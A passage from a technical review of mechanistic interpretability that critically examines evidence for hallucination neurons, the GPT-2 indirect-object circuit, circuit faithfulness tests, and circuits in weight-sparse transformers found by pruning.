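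Chen and colleagues say the original H-Neurons work reduced errors on factual questions, but its published interventions do not show this. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also cites the work as a method that reduces hallucinations. The CANS method adjusts all of a model's MLP neurons, using gradients to estimate how each one affects chosen words in the output and how much changing it would disturb other text. It reduced the hallucination rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 17.75% to 0.75%. The team calculated the adjustments using answers from the same benchmark. The result shows that changing neurons can reduce hallucination on a benchmark, but not that a few neurons selected by a probe are responsible for hallucination.

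Current evidence does not support the claim that models use H-Neurons to produce hallucinations. The claim that the neurons affect compliance is more plausible, but it rests on an experiment without control neurons. None of the four follow-up studies of detection or suppression repeated that experiment.

### Over-compliance as the mechanism

Gao and colleagues propose that a model hallucinates because it tries to give the user an answer even when it does not know one, and that the H-Neurons encode this tendency. The classifier shows that the neurons predict false answers, and the scaling experiment suggests that they affect compliance, but the experiments do not show that compliance causes the false answers. In a set of 35 neurons, some could respond to obscure questions while others influence compliance, with no neuron doing both. The scaling experiment cannot rule this out because it scales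 all the neurons together.

Gao and colleagues also applied their classifiers to the base versions of the six models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The classifiers still predicted false answers better than chance on all three factual datasets. In most of the models, instruction training changed the weights of the selected neurons less than those of typical neurons. These results are good evidence that the predictive signal forms during pretraining. But they did not scale the neurons in the base models, so the effect on compliance could still arise during instruction training, if that training changes how other parts of the model respond to these neurons.

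The claim about mechanism is therefore unsupported too. Researchers could test it by scaling the selected neurons one at a time, doing the same to random neurons from the same layers, and counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. If over-compliance causes hallucination through these neurons, suppressing the ones that promote compliance should turn false answers into refusals and leave most correct answers unchanged.

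## Circuits in ordinary language models, tested again

The H-Neurons studies produced lists of neurons without identifying what activates them or which later parts of the model use their output. A circuit claim has to identify both, by naming the connections as well as the parts, and it usually assigns each part a function. Researchers usually call a circuit's score on a sufficiency test its faithfulness. Besides sufficiency and necessity, they test for completeness by disabling the same few parts in the circuit and in the full model and checking that the two still behave alike. If the full model performs much better, it has a route that the circuit leaves out.

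### The indirect object circuit

Much of the work on the task with Mary and John goes back to Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who described a circuit for it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They used 15 templates to generate sentences in which John's name occurs twice and the right answer is Mary, the indirect object. Over 100,000 of these sentences, the model's margin in favour of the right name averaged 3.56, and it scored that name higher 99.3% of the time.

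A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads carry this out:

| Class of head | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
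| Induction | 4 | Find the same position through the record left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

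The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, replaces what one head sends along one route with its output from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and leaves the other routes unchanged. Three heads had a strong direct effect in raising the margin. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those three, and for the heads that influence those in turn. They also tested what some of the heads do separately. When they passed the representation of a name through a name mover's weights, the name was among the five highest-scoring words over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

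To test sufficiency, the team set every head outside the circuit to its average output over three-name sentences from the same template. These averages preserve the grammar but not which name occurs twice. The circuit kept a margin of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This score covers only the attention heads, because all the MLP layers ran normally. The model could not do the task when they disabled every MLP layer after the first.

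The circuit was weakest on completeness. The team had already added the backup heads because the model still performs well without its name movers. With the backups included, the circuit and the full model behaved alike when the team disabled random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit's margin and the full model's as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original margin. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

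A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's margin, while the full circuit missed it by 0.46. But it was easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. Leaving out heads that the model uses can therefore improve a faithfulness score, especially if some of those heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

### How the measurement changes the score

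Faithfulness scores also depend on what researchers put in place of the parts they disable. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that seemingly minor choices in the ablation could change the scores a lot. Mahale (2026) summarises their work in *Explanation Multiplicity* and takes it to mean that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth. They found circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tries removing each connection and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a set amount. Removing a connection means making it carry activations from a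 corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones.

When the team tested the circuits with the same replacement used to find them, circuits from the four larger models averaged about 88% to 96% accuracy. When the team used average activations instead, circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, and with zeros it fell close to chance in the larger models. The discovery method selects connections under one kind of replacement, so its circuits have an advantage when the test uses the same kind.

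How a study treats connections matters at least as much. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any head or layer in the circuit, including those that the discovery method rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of one set of connections by 85 percentage points. This looser test is reasonable if the claim is only that certain heads and layers are enough, but it cannot support a claim about how they connect.

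### Strict tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria into statistical tests. The three strictest are these:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- Independence: after the researchers disable the circuit, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
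- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to it. They assume that such a path does nothing useful.

Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. The four discovered in trained models did worse. One for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing docstrings (descriptions inside computer code) passed only minimality. The indirect object circuit failed all three, as did one that picks a later year to complete a date range.

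These failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. A circuit that kept exactly 87% of the model's margin on every sentence would be a good approximation, but it would lose every comparison in the equivalence test. Passing also means only that the test found no departure from the ideal, and a test with few examples is less likely to find one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits are far from random subnetworks. But the failures count against calling these circuits minimal. In two cases, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

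### Sentences the algorithm cannot solve

The proposed algorithm crosses out repeated names, so it has no answer left if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tried such sentences on the full model, which then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, but they did not run the circuit on them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did so in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They repeated "Mary" by inserting short sentences such as "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink. The margins were these:

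| Sentences | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit solved sentences that its algorithm cannot solve, and did so better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the original sentences, the second "John" is the only word with much influence on the duplicate-token heads, so the circuit includes only that word's connections to them. The test replaces the input those heads receive from every other word with averages. On the new sentences, the heads therefore receive no information that "Mary" is repeated too, so they mark only "John" as a duplicate and the circuit outputs "Mary". In the full model, some of the same heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

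When the team searched for circuits on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads. They had to add 10 connections to the original 110 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The circuit's margins then fell to 1.62 and 0.97, much closer to the model's. This is good evidence that the heads are part of how GPT-2 handles a range of such sentences. The evidence for the three-step algorithm is weaker, because the algorithm does not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Word order seems to be part of the explanation. When "Mary" occurred twice, the model's margin averaged 2.83 if the right name came first in the sentence and 1.20 if it came second. One previous-token head attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

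### The same parts for every task

A circuit could pass a necessity test and still describe a task poorly, because its parts might vary from prompt to prompt or the same parts might appear for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science exam questions, and difficult science exam questions.

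For each task, they paired 1,000 prompts with altered versions that had different answers. They scored each part of the model much as Han and colleagues scored neurons, multiplying the change in its activation by the answer's estimated sensitivity to that activation. The top 10% of parts formed the circuit for each prompt, and the parts in at least half of those circuits formed the circuit for the task. They did this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate sensitivity differently, and at two levels of detail. At the coarser level, the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, between 234 and 1,188 per model. At the finer level, they were single MLP neurons, between 229,376 and 350,208 per model.

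Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on held-out prompts from zeroing the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
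| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, zeroing the circuit for addition harmed addition hardly more than zeroing the circuit for science questions did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros produced very similar drops in performance, so the result does not depend on using zeros.

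Zeroing several whole MLP layers may destroy a model's performance on almost any task. If ablating either of two circuits reduces accuracy to the floor, the drops will be equal even if one circuit is better suited to the task. The researchers partly addressed this by ablating only the parts exclusive to one task's circuit, counting only parts that recurred in every prompt. For most tasks, this still harmed the other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive parts removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

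The neuron circuits were specific but far less consistent. In a model with 229,376 neurons, a prompt's circuit contains about 22,900, and a reuse of 3.9% means that only about 900 of them belong to the task's circuit. That is still many more than chance would produce, since if each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of neurons, almost none would appear in half of the prompts. Zeroing the recurring neurons did substantial damage on most tasks but none on the indirect object task, which fits the earlier evidence that attention heads do most of the computation for that task. For Gemma-2-2B, the same analysis with sparse autoencoder features gave results close to those for neurons.

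Different tasks may use different features inside the same head or layer, so circuits made of whole heads or layers can overlap even if the computations differ. This is one reason some researchers trace circuits neuron by neuron, and others prune models trained to have few connections.

The two scoring methods also selected different parts for the same task. EAP-IG's and RelP's coarse circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. EAP-IG seems to select certain parts regardless of the task, which would produce this pattern. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits. Some of the apparent sharing between tasks may therefore come from the method, although RelP's coarse circuits also showed little task specificity.

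### Are different circuits interchangeable?

If two searches return different circuits for the same behaviour, the model may have several mechanisms, or the searches may have picked different parts of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues favour the second explanation for their copying task. They extracted 75 circuits, using separate groups of words that ranged from rare to common, a mixed control group, and three fresh samples of each. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same group and 0.366 between two from different groups. Because overlap was almost as low within groups, the low overlap between groups is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

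To test this, the team started with the connections common to all five groups' circuits and added those found for only one group. In the largest model, this raised accuracy on that group by 75.6 percentage points and on the other groups by 73.3. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five groups recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The team also trained small transformers that used different parts for two rules, and the same procedure detected the difference. The negative result on word frequency is therefore unlikely to come from insensitive tests.

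But the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, the circuits for rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on more common words, while the circuits for more common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

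Mahale's results seem to contradict theirs. Mahale tested whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way, in a study of the documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the indirect object task, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published tools. The settings included the discovery method, the ablation method and the score used to decide how large the circuit should be. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

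A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how many parts are involved. Two combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

The 4% figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if a 10-connection circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, their overlap is only 0.1%. Mahale's published counts imply that size alone limits the overlap to 4% or less for 47% of pairs. Differences in size also inflate the disagreement between statements. Among circuits of equal size, with size left out of the statement, the layers named (early, middle or late) differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. So the discovered circuits carry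 information about where the behaviour takes place, but changing the settings can still change which part of the model it is attributed to.

Mahale's main evidence against interchangeability comes from Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, against an expected 59.7%, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits work differently.

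Bayat Makou and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result, with agreement of 78% to 93% in their four larger models, but this is close to what unrelated errors would produce. They did not correct for chance, and their circuits were usually right. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time will agree on 79% of examples even if their errors are unrelated, and at 96% accuracy they will agree on 92%. The claim that the circuits behave alike on individual examples therefore has to rest on the transfer experiments.

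Kappa has problems as well. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Circuits that cannot do the task provide little evidence about whether working circuits are interchangeable. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, each with almost a third of the model's connections. This is odd, because one would expect such large parts of the same model to fail on the same sentences. The study's random seeds changed which prompts it used, so some pairs of circuits may have been tested on different prompts, which would push kappa towards zero.

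Given these differences, the two studies are compatible. Different circuits can contain much the same working core when they come from one discovery method with settings chosen to give accurate circuits, but not necessarily when they come from many methods and settings, including ones that give poor circuits. Either way, a researcher cannot treat one discovered circuit as the only mechanism, or take a low overlap between circuits as proof that there are two mechanisms.

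### Several explanations that fit perfectly

Better data and a better search would not necessarily single out one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of it computed XOR perfectly by themselves.

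A simple example shows how two such circuits can even use different algorithms. Let $a$ and $b$ be the inputs, and suppose a network has four units with value 1 when their condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- $p$: $a$ or $b$ is true
- $q$: both are true
- $r$: $a$ is true and $b$ is not
- $s$: $b$ is true and $a$ is not

The network answers "true" if $p - q + r + s$ is above 0.5. It still computes XOR when $r$ and $s$ are set to zero, by checking that at least one input is true but not both. It also computes XOR when $p$ and $q$ are set to zero instead, by checking for the two ways in which exactly one input can be true. Each pair of units is therefore a perfect circuit of the same size. The full network uses both algorithms at once, so a completeness test would show that either pair leaves something out.

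One circuit can also have several interpretations. If a unit's activation is the number of true inputs (0, 1 or 2), a researcher can group 1 with 2 and read it as "at least one", or group 0 with 2 and read it as "exactly one". Both readings can fit an XOR circuit on every input. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they began with an algorithm and looked for units that matched it. More than one algorithm matched the network perfectly under interventions, and a single algorithm matched it in several places.

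They do not conclude that such explanations are worthless. An explanation that predicts what the model will do, or lets someone reliably change its behaviour, can be useful even if another would work as well. But passing the usual tests is not enough to establish how the network computes its answer.

### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that a circuit can change when the researcher adds, removes or replaces a few examples. The method runs an existing discovery algorithm 1,000 times, deleting each example with probability $p$ before each run. It keeps only the parts that the algorithm selects in more than a share $\tau$ of runs, with an allowance for sampling error.

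The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all the changed examples, and the run gives the same result as before. The share of runs that select a given part can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. A part selected in more than a share $\tau$ of runs will keep its majority as long as

$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

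For image models, the team used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which protects against one changed example but not two. Protecting against more changes requires deleting more examples. The largest guarantee they report covers 59 changes, and the inequality then requires each run to delete nearly 99% of the examples.

On GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the indirect object task used 12.9% of the connections, while the ordinary one used 30%. Both answered every test sentence correctly. For the task of choosing a later year, the figures were 1% and 4%. Ordinary discovery evidently includes many connections because of the particular examples it is run on.

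The results on images are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, certified circuits identified the right object 94% of the time, while the full model was right 7% of the time. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits generalise well. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of the one class it was built for, such as crocodiles, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. As with the sentences that repeated Mary's name, a circuit that does so much better than its model is not a faithful account of the model's failures.

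The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not the choice of discovery method, ablation or score. In Mahale's experiment, the examples mattered least. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sampled prompts, lowered the 73.2% disagreement by less than 0.1 points, while fixing the score lowered it by 13.8 points. A stable circuit is also not necessarily unique. In the four-unit XOR network, a discovery method that always kept $p$ and $q$ would return the same circuit for every set of examples but would never find $r$ and $s$.

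## Circuits in models trained to have few connections

Circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia are hard to separate partly because the models' neurons are densely connected and often polysemantic, so many overlapping sets of parts could be identified as the circuit. An alternative is to train a model with fewer connections, which makes its circuits easier to separate.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. (*H-Neurons* is by a different group, whose first author is also named Gao.) After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited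 how many activations could be nonzero, usually to one in four.

A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many units. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ("dense") models of similar ability, and the team doubts that they will ever match the most capable models.

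### Pruning a model to one task

The OpenAI team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. The nodes of a circuit are individual neurons, individual entries of an attention head's vectors, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

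To find the circuit, they froze the model and trained a mask. Each node has a mask value $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes. The node's activation $x_i$ becomes

$$x_i' = m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\mu_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is its average over the model's training data. The mask is the same for every prompt and every token. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

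so a node stays only if it lowers the task loss by more than $\lambda$. Gradient descent can't adjust a value that jumps between 0 and 1, so the team trained an underlying number for each node, kept the node if the number was above zero, and treated the jump as a smooth curve when calculating gradients. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. This method found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect.

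### A circuit that closes a string

In one task, the model sees a string of text that opens with a single or double quotation mark and has to close it with the same kind. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

1. At the opening mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer becomes positive for either kind of mark. The team calls it a quote detector.
2. Another neuron in the same layer becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. It classifies the type of mark.
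3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key, which determines how much attention a token receives. The last token has a constant positive query, so it attends to the opening mark.
4. The head uses the type classifier as its value, which is the information it copies. The last token therefore receives a positive number after a double mark and a negative number after a single one, and this decides the output.

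The team tested whether the query could be treated as constant by fixing it at one value throughout the training data. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the attention output to zero, so the simplification loses only a little. The two neurons, the key (with its query) and the value together have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

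Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. Part of this gap arises because every nonzero weight between two nodes in a circuit counts as an edge. A dense model has no zero weights, so if pruning leaves 10 entries of the residual stream and 10 neurons that read them, there are 100 edges between them. A sparse model with the same number of nodes might have only a dozen edges, so comparing the number of nodes is fairer.

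The team also tested whether the circuit was necessary for the task. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance fell sharply.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, and the best evidence for it comes from a prediction about new inputs. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the preceding tokens, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Opening brackets in a comment before a flat list also made the model close the list with two brackets. A circuit that pruning had assembled from unrelated parts would be unlikely to predict the full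 model's errors this well.

### Causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues write that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by replacing activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent. It has two requirements:

- If two activations of a node mean the same thing according to the explanation, swapping them should not affect performance. If the type classifier means only "double" or "single", its value at one double quotation mark should work equally well at any other.
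- If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with its value on any other text should not affect performance.

The team's circuits met the first requirement for some tasks but not for others. In a related experiment, the team allowed each node in a circuit only two values. This often worked, but some nodes have more than two meaningful values. One node in the bracket circuit has three: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

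Mean ablation is a weaker test than the second requirement. Suppose that 100 nodes outside a circuit each add +1 or −1 to the output at random. Mean ablation sets each node to its mean of 0, so together they add nothing. If their values are instead drawn independently from other texts, their sum has a standard deviation of 10 and would often outweigh a circuit that contributes 5. In early experiments, the OpenAI team found the second requirement much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

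They defended mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm a model far more often than help it. That is plausible for a circuit chosen beforehand, but less so for one found by training a mask, because the training selects combinations that help.

### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories, using three tasks. In the first, the model has to continue a clause about a named person with "he" or "she". In the second, it has to continue a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first name. In the third, it has to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

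The main result mostly held. For the two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. For the question mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so the advantage isn't only due to sparse models having fewer edges per node.

Drori then asked whether the circuits showed what the full models were doing. The first check was a nonsense task, similar to the random tags that Hewitt and Liang used for probes. The correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers over 95% of the time. The real pronoun task took only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is some evidence that pruning picks up structure in the model. But the model had no reason to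 learn the nonsense task, so a small circuit with a low loss can't by itself show that the full model performs a task.

Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the full model:

- In a pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belonged to one head. In the full model, that head attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all its query and key nodes, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names.
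- One node was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned one.
- Another node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

In the last case, a researcher who looked only at the pruned model would have described the node clearly, and wrongly.

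The most worrying result concerns prompts unlike those used to train the mask. For the task with two names, Drori trained the mask only on prompts where one name was male and the other female. Two rules give the same answers on these prompts: use the pronoun for the first name, or use the opposite of the pronoun for the second name. When both people have the same gender, only the first rule works. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have been using the first rule.

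Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got almost no same-gender prompts right, as they would if they used the second rule. Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably remove this failure, but the different outcomes across seeds show how little the task loss constrains the circuit. The full model might also contain a weak version of the second rule, which would fit its lower accuracy on same-gender prompts.

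Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation. The results therefore don't directly show how often the OpenAI circuits have the same faults. Drori later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

### How pruning can invent a circuit

The training objective for the mask rewards correct answers and small circuits. It does not penalize a circuit for computing the answer differently from the full model, and two features of transformers make such circuits easy to find.

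The parts that pruning removes can cancel each other. Suppose that the score for the right answer is

$$k + p - q,$$

where $k = 1$ and $p = q = 3$ on every prompt. Removing $p$ and $q$ together leaves the score at 1, so the circuit containing only $k$ looks complete. Yet removing $p$ alone would lower the score to −2. If pruning keeps $p$ and removes $q$, the score rises to 4, and the circuit does better than the full model. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find sets whose removal shifts the output in almost any desired direction, including towards the answers of a nonsense task.

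Layer normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream before each layer and before the output, is the other cause. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose the full stream has a component of 1 towards the right answer and a component of 10 in an unrelated direction. Dividing by its length, about 10.05, leaves 0.10 towards the right answer. If a pruned stream has a component of only 0.1 in each direction, its length is 0.14, and the same division leaves 0.71. The pruned model's component towards the right answer is a tenth as large before normalisation but about seven times as large afterwards. Drori measured the stream just before the final normalisation and found that it was smaller in the pruned model.

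### Remedies and their limits

An obvious way to prevent the rescaling is to record the factors by which the full model divides its activations and use the same factors in the pruned model. When Drori froze normalisation like this, the circuits became much larger for a given loss. On the two-name task, freezing improved the circuits' performance on same-gender prompts for the larger of two models but worsened it for the smaller, which Drori found surprising. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for every seed, so an unlucky choice of settings might explain the difference.

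To detect cancellation, researchers can remove only some of the apparently unneeded parts at a time. If $p$ and $q$ are irrelevant, the model should still work when only one of them is missing. Researchers can remove random subsets, or use gradients to search for the subset whose removal does the most damage, a method called adversarial ablation.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested both on a dense model with 67 million parameters. They first broke each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to one direction in the output. They then looked for the pieces that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her", a word to which the full model gives a probability of 0.586. Pruning with complete removal left six pieces, while pruning with random and adversarial removal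 left 150. The table gives the probability of "her" when the researchers removed the other pieces in different ways:

| How they removed the other pieces | Circuit of 6 pieces | Circuit of 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| In random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| In the most damaging amounts found | under 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is a badly incomplete description of the computation because it leaves out the parts that suppress other answers. It looks convincing at first because one pathway carries information about gender from "princess", the other responds to the verb "lost" and favours pronouns, and the circuit still works when "lady" replaces "princess". These pathways are also the two strongest in the larger circuit, so pruning did find important parts of the model.

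Random removal was not enough to expose this. The six-piece circuit had a higher probability under random removal than under complete removal, and pruning with random removal alone produced a 14-piece circuit that also collapsed under adversarial ablation.

In a task about closing an angle bracket, simply removing everything outside a pruned circuit failed to show that the full model needs certain attention pieces. Removing those pieces from the full model cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the pruned circuit left the probability near 1.000 when everything outside the circuit was absent, but lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial ablation.

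Bushnaq and colleagues think that most earlier methods for finding subnetworks share this weakness. Their remedy relies on an adversary, and a strong enough one can combine tiny, accidental effects from unused parts of a model until they change the output. The test would then reject explanations that most people would accept. The team has no principled way to decide how strong the adversary should be. They used a fairly weak one, with four steps of gradient search, both to find the 150-piece circuit and to test it. Across the whole model, pieces that their method classed as unimportant had a moderate effect after about 20 steps of search but an enormous one after 320.

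A more faithful circuit is harder to understand. The 150 pieces explain one word in one sentence, and the researchers interpreted only the main pathways.

### Is sparse training still worthwhile?

Drori concluded that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. As a next step, Drori recommended pruning both sparse and dense models with a more faithful method to see whether the sparse circuits are still smaller.

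In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero MLP weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, rather than pruning it, and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They tested each rule in two ways. Keeping the weight only where the rule applied should restore most of the performance lost when the weight is removed everywhere, and removing it only where the rule applied should cause most of the damage. They did not count rules that applied to more than half of all tokens.

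The percentages of weights with a successful rule were these:

| Model | Same text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects, which makes any rule about them harder to confirm. But the sparse models still did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size. This supports Drori's distinction between sparse training and pruning, because the rules describe weights in the running model. Most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

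Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 small and ranked its units by their estimated effect on four tasks. For two of the tasks, completing docstrings and identifying indirect objects, ablating the top units barely reduced performance or even improved it. This seems to contradict the OpenAI finding that the circuits are necessary. However, unlike the OpenAI team, Yan and colleagues did not limit the number of active units, and they selected units by ranking instead of training a mask. The failure may therefore come from how they selected the units rather than from the model.

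Their own method starts from an existing dense model and approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. After further training, the resulting model matched the loss of the sparse model trained from scratch, using under 1% as much training text. Ablating its selected units hurt performance on all four tasks, but these tests used mean ablation and included none of the adversarial cases that broke the six-piece circuit.

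In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed for Bushnaq and colleagues' approach by separating out only the pieces that process chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large remainder. They report reproducible and faithful circuits in toy models and small language models.

### Replacement models that skip steps

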